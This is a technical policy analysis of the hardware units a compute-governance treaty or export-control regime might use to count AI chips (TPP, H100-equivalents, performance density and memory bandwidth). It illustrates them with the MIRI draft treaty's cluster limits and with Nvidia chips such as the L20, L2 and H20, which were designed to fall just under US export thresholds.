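| 10^22 operations: monitoring required above this | 14.6 days | 7.3 days | 3.7 days |
| 10^23 operations: further training of existing models banned above this | 146 days | 73 days | 37 days |
| 10^24 operations: all training banned above this | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The H100 has no separate 4-bit speed, so the last column applies to newer chips with the same combined TPP, such as seven B200s.

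The times differ because TPP weights each operation by its bit length, while the draft's training limits count all operations equally. A violator who moves from 16-bit to 4-bit training gets four times as many operations from the same declared hardware.

This makes H100-equivalents less useful for relating hardware to training. The parties can still use the unit to estimate how quickly someone could break the ban, but only if they also know the number format. They would be prudent to assume the shortest format in which training works, which is still changing. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to spread widely in the past, and Nvidia already lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin. The draft's estimate of two years is therefore likely to fall to one year as 4-bit training spreads.

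Negotiators could remove the mismatch by counting training only in 16-bit equivalents. All three columns would then show four years for the largest run. But developers could perform four times as many operations in 4-bit training before reaching the ban's threshold. If those operations are nearly as useful as 16-bit ones, the ban would allow considerably more capable models.

A treaty could also count each chip by its speed in its fastest format, relative to the H100's 8-bit speed. Then 16 units would take two years to reach 10^24 operations in any chip's fastest format. A B200 would count as 4.5 units and a single Rubin as 17.7, more than the whole allowance of 16. But a chip could get a very high count from operations that use very few bits and are of little use in training. TPP prevents this by weighting operations by their bit length.

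It would probably be easier to keep the unit and lower the limit. Eight H100-equivalents would need two years to reach 10^24 operations at 4 bits, the same time as in the draft's calculation for 16 at 8 bits.

Even with 8-bit numbers, an unmonitored set of 16 H100s could exceed the draft's limit on modifying an existing model in about ten weeks, as the middle row of the table shows. The draft bans further training of more than 10^23 operations on models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025, many of which developers have openly released for anyone to download. The two-year estimate applies only to training a new model from scratch.

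### Why 16, and is it too low?

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise. They wanted to allow small-scale training without supervision, and they judge that what 16 H100s can do in a realistic time probably poses little risk if the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a hobbyist with a few old games consoles would not reach that capacity by accident.

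The need to enforce the limit constrains how low it can be set. The drafters think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. They concede that even a limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce, but say that it might still have to be lowered, for example to 8.

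In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter argued that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs now use about 5 × 10^26 operations, and on the commenter's figures, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to perform that many. The commenter suggested allowing about 64 H100s, which would take some 50 years to match such a run even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

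MIRI replied that the draft aims to prevent runs of 10^24 operations, which are 500 times smaller. Both sides use the same formula and reference chip, and nearly all of their disagreement is about how large a training run is dangerous. MIRI also recommended using the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves the commenter's times. This second disagreement is about the unit, but it changes the answer only by a factor of two.

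The commenter's proposal looks generous by the draft's standards. With 64 H100s, a violator could reach 10^24 operations in six months at 8 bits. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which the same chips could perform in a year and a half. The proposal also allows little room for better algorithms. At the threefold annual improvement the drafters assume, a tenfold gain takes about two years, so the 50-year estimate depends on the research restrictions holding for decades.

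Another commenter pointed out that a frontier training run would not fit in the memory of such a small cluster. This objection applies to the unit, whatever number is chosen, because it implies that arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to what a cluster can train.

The draft treats its numbers as provisional. If a delay would create a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body can immediately change the size at which a chip cluster is covered. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The technical body can also propose changes to definitions, but a new unit would require every party to recalculate its register. It is therefore more important to get the unit right at the start than the numbers.

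### When the H100 is obsolete

Epoch AI chose the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* reported that older generations have been used to train leading models for roughly four years, and on that basis predicted that H100s and H200s would still be used this way throughout 2026. Any agreement that lasts for decades will still be in force after these chips have gone out of use.

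The MIRI draft defines the unit as a TPP of 15,840, so one can calculate H100-equivalents by dividing TPP by that number, whether or not a working H100 exists. Epoch AI still published totals in H100-equivalents in November 2026.

Updating the reference chip would be worse for a treaty than keeping it fixed. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), Li and Bye of Epoch AI estimated future production in "GB300-equivalent" processors, which suits a forecast of chips not yet built. But if a treaty allowed 16 of whichever chip was currently the best, the limit would loosen with every generation. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 Rubins would reach 10^24 operations in 83 days, compared with two years for 16 H100s.

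A fixed limit of 16 always represents the same rate of arithmetic, but some of the reasons for choosing it depend on conditions that change, such as the exemption for hobbyists, which depends on price. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 at $22,000 to $30,000, so sixteen cost roughly $350,000 to $480,000 without the rest of the server. Huang said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so seven of them, with almost the same total TPP, would cost $210,000 to $280,000. If the price per unit of performance keeps falling, more small companies and eventually some individuals will exceed the limit, even though their hardware is no more dangerous by the treaty's own measure.

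The H100-equivalent has also become a worse guide to how well chips run models. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Li measured agent capacity with a new index, introduced in *Inference Performance Index* (2026), that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. A register in H100-equivalents would therefore have missed much of the growth. This is a limited problem for the MIRI draft, which restricts training but leaves people free to run existing models. An agreement that restricted how many AI agents a state could run would need a different unit.

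## Performance density: processing performance per unit of chip area

TPP and H100-equivalents rate a chip by how much arithmetic it can do, whatever its size. Performance density rates it by how much it can do per square millimetre of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this measure to the US export controls in October 2023, with the formula:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

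Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* gives the H100 a density of 19.4. *All In*, an analysis of the October rule by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives 6.04 for the H100's predecessor, the A100. The two dies are about the same size (826 square millimetres for the A100), so the difference comes from the H100's newer design and manufacturing process.

### Which silicon counts

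The applicable die area is the total area of the chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface of the silicon, often as a thin fin, instead of lying flat. This gives better control of the current and lets factories make the transistor smaller. According to CSET, non-planar transistors are typically made with a process of 16 nanometres or below.

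Exporters count the area of whole logic dies but not of separate stacks of memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) covers two harder cases. If a package combines several chiplets, which are small dies that each do part of the work, exporters count only the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors. If logic dies are stacked, exporters add up the area of every layer, so a stack has the same density as the same dies laid side by side.

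These rules make it harder to lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap components. If memory stacks or planar chiplets counted toward the area, a manufacturer could add some to the package and divide the same TPP by a larger area. But density is undefined for a chip with only planar transistors, because its applicable area is zero.

### The October 2023 limits

Officials wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with many smaller ones. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* reports that one official told reporters the density limit was aimed at "chiplet workarounds", in which someone strings chips together to get similar performance.

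Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal pieces. Each piece has a TPP of 3,960, below the 4,800 cut-off, but together they can do as much arithmetic as before. TPP and area have both fallen by three quarters, so the density of each piece is still 19.4 and a density limit still applies to it.

CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the TPP cut-off to 1,600 but that this alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. By adding density, they could apply the lower figure only to newer, more efficient designs. Data-centre chips need a full licence for export to China if they have either:

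- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

The 5.92 limit is just below the A100's density, as Rhodium Group points out. A second tier covers data-centre chips with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For these chips, the exporter can use the same lighter procedure as for the fastest gaming cards. The two tiers overlap, so it is easier to see them as a grid:

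| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | free | free | free | free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | free | free | lighter procedure | full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | free | lighter procedure | lighter procedure | full licence |
| 4,800 or more | full licence | full licence | full licence | full licence |

Under the grid, the most powerful single-die chip that a manufacturer can sell without either procedure has, in practice, a TPP of about 2,400, or 15% of an H100's. A chip just under that TPP needs more than about 750 square millimetres of logic, nearly as much as the A100 has, to stay below a density of 3.2. A chip above it needs at least 1,500 square millimetres, or two very large dies.

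Below a TPP of 1,600, density has no effect. A designer who cut an H100 into ten pieces, each with a TPP of 1,584, could export them all freely. The density limit raised the number of pieces needed from four to ten, which makes the workaround more expensive but still possible.

### The L20 and the L2

Analysts at first thought the new limits would hold. In ChinaTalk's podcast *New Export Controls!*, recorded when the rule came out, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called it "near perfect" at closing gaps. In *Wafer Wars*, published on 24 October, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) predicted that Nvidia could not get around the rule even with a completely new design. The density limit, they wrote, would force it back to the level of its V100 chip from 2017.

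Sixteen days later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of the L20, L2 and H20, three chips that fit under the limits.

Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives the L20 a speed of 239 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 239 × 8 = 1,912. According to TechPowerUp, a database of chip specifications, it uses Nvidia's AD102 die, which has an area of 609 square millimetres. Its density is therefore:

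1,912 ÷ 609 ≈ 3.14

This is 2% below the limit of 3.2 that applies at this TPP. The limit would allow a TPP of up to about 1,949 on the same die, so Nvidia used nearly all the performance allowed.

The L2 avoids the controls instead by keeping its TPP below the floor of 1,600, where density doesn't matter. Its 8-bit speed is 193 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,544, or 3.5% below the floor. Its density is quite high. Asia Times reported that the three chips' densities ranged from 14.9% to 26.8% of the H100's. The top of that range is about 5.2, which must be the L2's density, since the other two are close to 3. Dividing 1,544 by 5.2 gives an area of about 297 square millimetres. The L2 therefore probably uses Nvidia's AD104 die, which measures 294.5 square millimetres according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace and GeForce RTX 40-Series*.

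The table compares both chips with similar Nvidia products that the rule restricts. The speeds of the L40 and L4 come from data sheets by NVIDIA (2023), and FPSBench's *GPU Comparison* confirms that the L40 and L20 share a die. The L4 uses the AD104.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40 | 362 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | lighter procedure |
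| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | free |
| L4 | 242.5 | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | full licence |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | about 295 | about 5.2 | free |

The original workaround is still available with these chips. A buyer can match the arithmetic performance of one H100 with about eight L20s or ten L2s, though linking them into one machine is a separate problem.

### Unused silicon and older factories

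The L20 and the L4 have almost the same TPP, but the L20 is free of controls and the L4 needs a full licence. The L20 has half the performance density because its chip area is twice as large.

TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia enabled 11,776 of the AD102's 18,432 processing cores in the L20, so 36% are switched off. The disabled cores still count toward the chip's area because exporters measure the whole die. If they counted only the enabled share, the L20's performance density would be roughly 4.9 and the chip would fall in the second tier. Any unused area on a modern logic die lowers performance density in this way. Patel and colleagues had argued that adding blank silicon could not help Nvidia because the rule accounted for it, but that is true only of planar filler.

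Advanced silicon is expensive, which limits how far a company would take this. Large dies are also more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. In Rhodium Group's example, a wafer with 20 random defects would yield 580 good dies out of 600 for a small phone processor, but only 46 out of 66 for the A100. However, a product that needs only two thirds of its cores can use many of the faulty dies, so it may cost less than expected for its area. A state trying to hide its capacity might accept the expense anyway.

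An older manufacturing process also lowers density, because it fits fewer arithmetic units into each square millimetre. CSET notes that denser chips usually use less energy and make it cheaper to train large models. But less dense chips can do the same calculations if their owner runs more of them and pays for the extra electricity. For example, an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,350 has a density of 2.9 and falls outside both tiers, yet seven such chips have more combined TPP than an H100.

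In a treaty, this would favour the party with the less advanced factories. Its chips would more often fall below a density limit, even if it built enough of them to match the other side's total performance.

### Chips not designed or marketed for data centres

The exemption for other chips with a TPP below 4,800 applies regardless of their performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it so that the wider limits would not cover more and more consumer chips as technology improved.

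Without the exemption, the density limits would have covered many gaming cards. The RTX 4090D uses the same AD102 die as the L20 but has about two and a half times the TPP. The 4090D's TPP of about 4,708 gives it a density of 7.7, well above the stricter limit, but it is exempt because Nvidia sells it for gaming.

To decide whether a chip qualifies, officials and lawyers check for features specific to data centres, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and consider how the designer advertises the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US industry's trade group, asked the agency to define "datacenter" in the regulations. It suggested defining the term as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data, and proposed that officials also consider technical criteria.

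The association also objected to the density limit, arguing that there is no security reason to deny the lighter procedure to a data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 merely because its density is 5.92 or more. This is reasonable for a single chip, but the limit exists because buyers can combine many chips. That rationale makes the exemption for gaming cards harder to justify, because buyers can combine them too.

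A treaty could not rely on how chips are marketed, because a government that makes chips for its own use need not advertise them and could describe them however it liked. Design features are better evidence, but a designer can leave out a socket or replace it with another kind of connection.

### What density could do in a treaty

Density cannot measure a stock of chips, because it is a ratio and summing the densities of different chips gives no meaningful total. When US officials needed a limit on quantity, they used TPP. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a licence exception that let each company in partly restricted countries receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, or the equivalent TPP in other chips. A treaty could therefore use density only to decide whether a given chip counts at all.

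A treaty that already adds up performance has much less need for a performance density test. A running total has other weaknesses, but splitting a chip into smaller ones does not reduce it. The ten pieces of an H100 that escape the US limits still add up to one H100-equivalent. Under the MIRI draft, an owner could keep 132 L20s or 164 L2s outside a declared facility, but neither set would have a higher total TPP than the sixteen H100s that the draft also allows.

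A density test could weaken the treaty. If the parties counted only chips with a density of 3.2 or more, a state could own 10,000 L20s, with the combined TPP of about 1,200 H100s, and declare none of them. The parties could prevent this by setting the limit much lower, but then it would exclude few chips and save inspectors little work.

The best remaining use of performance density is to judge individual chips when officials cannot keep a total, as with the MIRI draft's rules on new chips at the factory and on sales to states outside the agreement. In both cases, a low TPP floor combined with a density limit could cover small, efficient chips while leaving out old hardware and most ordinary electronics.

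Performance density would not separate AI chips from gaming cards, however. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a density of about 8.7, which is higher than that of the A100, a chip Nvidia designed for AI in data centres. Density mostly distinguishes new chips from old ones, which is why the US rule needed a separate exclusion for consumer products.

Performance density works better on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer, though that may change. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors fell in the second tier, although officials probably had not meant to control CPUs. Three processors from another company, Tachyum, appeared to need a full licence. The paper predicts that more CPUs will cross the limits as designers add circuits for multiplying matrices. Some of these may deserve to count, since Alibaba's cloud business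 already advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models.

Officials would also need the die area, which companies do not always publish. CSET could not find it for some of the chips it analysed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lets exporters who don't know a chip's density authorise the agency to ask the designer.

Memory can also distinguish AI chips from CPUs, which rarely have the high-bandwidth memory that most data-centre AI chips use. But a test for high-bandwidth memory would miss the L20, which uses ordinary graphics memory.

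## Memory bandwidth: how fast a chip can read a model

TPP, H100-equivalents and performance density all depend on how fast a chip can do arithmetic. But a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory, and when it runs a language model, the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but can read 4.0 terabytes per second.

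### The roofline rule

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that developers set during training. Even a small language model has too many weights to fit in a typical processor's built-in caches, so they sit in separate memory and the processor reads them as it needs them. How much this slows the chip depends on how many operations it does with each byte it reads. The roofline rule, which Williams and colleagues published in 2009, gives the limit:

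attainable operations per second = the lesser of peak operations per second and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The limit rises with the number of operations per byte until it reaches the chip's balance point, then stays flat. The balance point is the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth. For the H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 990 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on making language models faster, gives the same figure for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Faster memory helps only below the balance point, where the arithmetic units are idle part of the time for lack of data. Above it, arithmetic is the bottleneck.

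### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. In the simplest designs, the chip reads every weight for each new token and uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte it reads. At that rate, an H100 reaches about 0.3% of its peak computing speed.

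*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time for each token:

seconds per token = (bytes of weights + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip reads again for every new token. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the text is short enough to ignore the cache, an H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, so it can generate at most 208 tokens a second. The arithmetic alone would take about 0.016 milliseconds per token.

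Longer texts slow the model down. In a typical model of this size, the cache grows by 131,072 bytes with every token: 32 layers × 8 heads (parallel parts of a layer) × 128 numbers per head × 2 sets of numbers × 2 bytes per number. After 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up 13.1 gigabytes, almost as much as the weights, and the H100's maximum speed falls to about 115 tokens a second.

Real chips run slower than this. To measure the shortfall, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* divides the minimum time by the median time of 30 measured steps. A chip would score 1 if it read data at its full advertised bandwidth throughout.

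Memory bandwidth has one clear advantage over TPP as a unit because it does not depend on a number format. If developers store a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, any chip can read the model about four times as fast, but the chip's bandwidth stays the same. Bandwidth can also be added up across chips.

### Serving many users at once

A chip that serves several users can read each weight once and apply it to all of their texts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that operators process requests in large batches for this reason. With 16-bit weights, the chip performs about one operation per byte read for each user in the batch, so an H100 needs roughly 295 users to reach its balance point.

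Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results from the benchmarking group MLCommons for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system at different batch sizes. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated about 48,900 a second, 61 times as many, but each user got only 32. Users also waited longer for an answer to begin. In the slowest tenth of cases, the wait was at least 9.2 seconds with 1,536 requests, compared with at least 0.2 seconds with five.

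Batching does not help with the cache, because each user's text has its own cache. According to *GQLA*, the step that reads the cache does about one operation per byte in the standard model design. Newer designs do more operations per byte, but bandwidth can still be the bottleneck when texts are long, even with many users.

All the tokens in a user's prompt are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and do many operations with each weight it reads. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast the chip can do this, as it does when developers train a model on existing text.

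### How Nvidia designed the H20

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the October 2023 export rule, which limited TPP and performance density but not memory. The Institute for Progress gives the chip's speed as 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its die is the same size as the H100's, about 815 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9. At those values, exporting it required neither a full licence nor the lighter procedure.

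For the H20, Nvidia had cut the H100's arithmetic speed by 85% and used faster memory, so the balance point is about 37 operations per byte, an eighth of the H100's. *GQLA* gives about 31 for the H20-3e, a later version with even faster memory. The paper notes that this chip reverses the historical trend of arithmetic speed growing faster than bandwidth.

The table shows the most tokens per second that each chip could generate with the 8-billion-weight model, according to the roofline rule. These figures leave out the cache.

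| Users at once | H100 | H20 | H20's speed relative to the H100's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 | 248 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 3,330 | 3,980 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 9,160 | 9,190 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 26,600 | 9,190 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 61,500 | 9,190 | 0.15 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 up to about 44 users, then quickly falls behind. With longer texts, it keeps its lead. At 10,000 tokens per user, each cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes, and an H100 runs out of memory at about 48 users. Memory bandwidth still limits both chips at that point, so the H20 is 19% faster at every batch size the H100 can hold.

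### Is the H20 really 20% faster?

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. It took the figure from an article that Patel and colleagues published in November 2023, before the H20 entered mass production. They put the advantage at "over 20%" for language models. This is very close to the 19% difference in memory bandwidth, so they may have calculated it from the specifications.

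The website besthub.dev reports a test of single chips running Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on 16 requests at a time. Averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 and 1.8 times as fast as the older A100. It was slower than the H100 at reading prompts and faster at writing answers, as the roofline rule predicts, since 16 requests is well below the H20's balance point. The source is obscure and the test covers only one small model, but the 20% figure looks about right for writing text in small batches. It is too high for a whole job that includes reading prompts, and wrong for very large batches of short texts.

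### 107 H20s or 16 H100s

An H20 counts as 0.149 H100-equivalents, so the MIRI draft's limit of 16 would let an owner keep 107 H20s outside a declared facility.

| | 16 H100s | 107 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | 253,440 | 253,376 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 54 TB/s | 428 TB/s |
| Total memory | 1,280 GB | 10,272 GB |
| Approximate price of the chips | $350,000–480,000 | $1.3 million |

The two sets count the same, but the H20s have eight times the bandwidth, so they could generate about eight times as many tokens per second in small batches.

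The 107 H20s could also hold many more copies of a large model than the 16 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so it takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. The H100s have room for one copy, with about 609 gigabytes left for caches. The H20s have room for 15 copies at seven chips each, but that leaves almost no space for caches. At eight chips each, they could hold 13 copies, with about 97 gigabytes per copy left for caches. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $12,000 per H20, the 107 H20s cost about three times as much as the 16 H100s, but an owner who wanted to run models would still get far more for the money.

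The same mismatch would appear in a national register. The Institute for Progress estimated that three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.33 million H20s by April 2025. Those chips would count as about 200,000 H100-equivalents but have the memory bandwidth of 1.6 million H100s.

MIRI's later limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per cluster largely fixes the problem for the H20. Each chip has 96 gigabytes, so an unmonitored cluster could have at most 13. Their combined bandwidth would be 52 terabytes per second, slightly less than that of 16 H100s. The limit on memory capacity also limits bandwidth here because adding a stack of this memory usually adds both.

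The second limit does not apply to chips with ordinary graphics memory. An owner could keep 132 L20s, each with a bandwidth of about 0.86 terabytes per second, for a total of 114 terabytes per second. That is about twice the bandwidth of 16 H100s.

### Does memory matter less than arithmetic?

MIRI's drafters rank memory below arithmetic speed. Whether they are right depends on the kind of work.

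In pre-training, the initial training of a model on a large body of text, the text already exists, so chips can process thousands of tokens together and do many operations for each byte they read. The Institute for Progress, which wanted tighter controls on the H20, agrees that H100s are much better for this work. One H20 should do roughly 15% as much pre-training as an H100, which matches the MIRI draft's count.

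An owner can still pre-train a model on H20s by using more of them. The Institute for Progress thinks the Chinese company Tencent may have trained its model Hunyuan-Large on H20s. Tencent's published code mentions the chips, but only in instructions for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The institute calculates that the full training, a reported 3.5 × 10^24 operations, would have taken between four and nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s. A limit on total TPP handles this case well, because the extra chips add to the total.

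Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it is a kind of training that includes inference. The model writes many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, so it depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while adjusting the weights depends mostly on arithmetic. Developers also use inference to produce artificial training data. The Institute for Progress argues that the export controls date from a time when inference was only a small part of building leading models.

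How much this favours the H20 depends on how the work divides. Suppose that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at writing attempts and 6.7 times slower at everything else:

| Share of an H100's time spent writing | Speed of one H20 relative to one H100 | Speed of 107 H20s relative to 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| All | 1.2 | 8.0 |

The shares are illustrative, and real ones vary between training runs. But even at an equal split, a set of H20s that just fits within the limit would finish the run in a little over half the time. The calculation assumes fairly small batches or long texts. A developer who could generate thousands of short attempts at once would gain less from the H20, or nothing.

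This problem does not affect the drafters' estimates of training time. They assume that chips run at half their peak speed, and 107 H20s have the same combined peak as 16 H100s. Neither set could therefore reach 10^23 operations, the draft's limit for further training of existing models, faster than its TPP allows. But H100s generating text in small batches run far below half their peak, while H20s get much closer to theirs. If generating text took up 90% of the H100s' time, a reinforcement-learning run that took them a year would take the H20s about two and a half months, for the same number of operations.

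For inference, the drafters' ranking is often wrong. TPP understates an H20's speed at generating text by a factor of eight in small batches. It is about right only for processing prompts and for generating very large batches of short texts.

### The April 2025 limits

The Institute for Progress urged the US government to stop H20 exports. It argued that the orders probably broke a separate rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers, which the regulations define partly by speed on 32-bit numbers. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s would qualify as a supercomputer, and that the companies had ordered enough for almost 500 of them.

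For the longer term, the institute suggested two ways to cover inference chips. The first was to add memory bandwidth to TPP and performance density as an export-control measure. The second was to restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory of a kind already restricted when sold separately. The institute thought the second would be simpler to write but less flexible than a bandwidth limit, which officials can easily raise or lower.

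US policy on the chip changed several times that year. On 9 April, the broadcaster NPR reported that the administration had backed off from restricting the H20. Within days, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that H20 exports to China would need a licence. Officials sent the requirement directly to companies instead of publishing a rule, so the numerical limits are known from press reports. A chip reportedly needed a licence if it had any of the following:

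- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more;
- bandwidth to other devices of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more; or
- a combined total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more.

The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the first limit.

Nvidia responded with the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses graphics memory. Press reports put its bandwidth at 1,398 gigabytes per second, 0.1% below the limit. The institute's second proposal would not have covered this chip, because it has no high-bandwidth memory.

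Nvidia had again designed a chip to fit just under a limit, but this time meeting the limit made the chip much worse at the work officials were worried about. The RTX Pro 6000D has 35% of the H20's bandwidth, so it can write text for a single user at only about 35% of the H20's speed, provided the model fits in its memory. The H20, by contrast, has 85% less TPP than the H100 but is slightly faster at the same task. It is therefore much harder to keep a chip fast at writing text under a bandwidth limit than under a TPP limit.

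In July 2025 the US government reversed its position and said it would license H20 exports. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. According to the Institute for Progress, the ban was ostensibly meant to promote domestic chips, but Beijing may have wanted leverage to obtain a better Nvidia chip.

The United States later approved sales of the H200. Until then, the H20 had been the most advanced Nvidia chip allowed into China, Cao reported in the South China Morning Post. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's, and its memory is 20% faster.

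The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) sets the terms of these sales. It offers case-by-case review to chips below set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. The H20 is below both limits but is poorly suited to the rule's other conditions. For example, the total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers. The H20 was designed for China, so it probably has few US sales, which would keep its export limit low. Chinese buyers who can get the H200 would also have little reason to want the H20.

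### Measuring inference capacity directly

Memory bandwidth sometimes predicts inference speed better than TPP does, but it can also mislead. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, but its inference throughput is only about 9% higher, according to guidance from Amazon's cloud business cited by Nexithon Technologies. TPP would have predicted no difference, and bandwidth a much larger one.

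The inference index by Li shows a bigger gap. It rates Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 used in racks of 72, at about 25 times an H100 for running AI agents. But the GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100 on 8-bit numbers, and its memory bandwidth, about 8 terabytes per second, is only 2.4 times as high, so neither measure comes close to explaining the rating.

Some of the remainder comes from the links between chips. In the rack, the GB300 scores about 1.9 times as high as the B300 in servers of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. Agents also work with long texts, which need large caches, and the GB300 has more memory to hold them.

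This helps explain why Li found faster yearly growth in agent capacity (4.6-fold) than in 8-bit computing capacity (2.6-fold). Both figures cover the same period and describe the stock of chips at its end, so dividing one by the other shows that each unit of computing capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, but that figure refers to chips sold each quarter and is not comparable with the 4.6-fold figure.

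A treaty could use an index like this as its unit, but the score would depend on the workload, so the parties would have to agree on the model, the length of the texts, the number of users and how long each user may wait. Nexithon Technologies recommends "goodput", the number of requests per second that a system completes within every time limit set for them. A system's total output can keep rising with more users while its goodput falls, because more answers arrive late.

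Software and storage also affect the result. WEKA and Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on 512 simultaneous coding sessions, in runs of eight hours. Adding shared flash storage for old caches increased the number of tokens it generated per hour by a factor of 3.7. Without that storage, 60% of the work of reading prompts went into recalculating earlier results. A state could therefore nearly quadruple its measured capacity without adding chips, or report a low figure by testing with poor software. Indexes of this kind are useful for estimating what a stock of chips can do, but a register needs a figure that depends only on the hardware, as bandwidth does.

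### What "total DRAM bandwidth" leaves out

A treaty that used memory bandwidth would have to specify which memory counts. It could adopt the definition in the January 2026 rule, which uses "total DRAM bandwidth". This is the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which data moves between a chip and its dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the usual kind of main memory in computers.

The definition covers DRAM both inside and outside the chip's package. The RTX Pro 6000D, which uses graphics memory outside the package, therefore counts on the same terms as the H20, which uses high-bandwidth memory inside it. If a chip reaches remote DRAM through its links to other devices, that bandwidth can count as interconnect bandwidth instead. All other DRAM bandwidth must go into the total, so a designer cannot lower the score by moving memory off the package or connecting it in an unusual way.

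A measure of DRAM bandwidth misses the static random-access memory (SRAM) inside processors, which is faster than DRAM but takes up much more silicon per bit. Most AI chips use SRAM only for caches, but Groq and Cerebras, two AI chip designers, use it to hold the model itself. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* reports that Groq's chip, the LPU, has no high-bandwidth memory, yet can move 150 terabytes of data a second. That is about 45 times the H100's memory bandwidth, and none of it counts as DRAM bandwidth.

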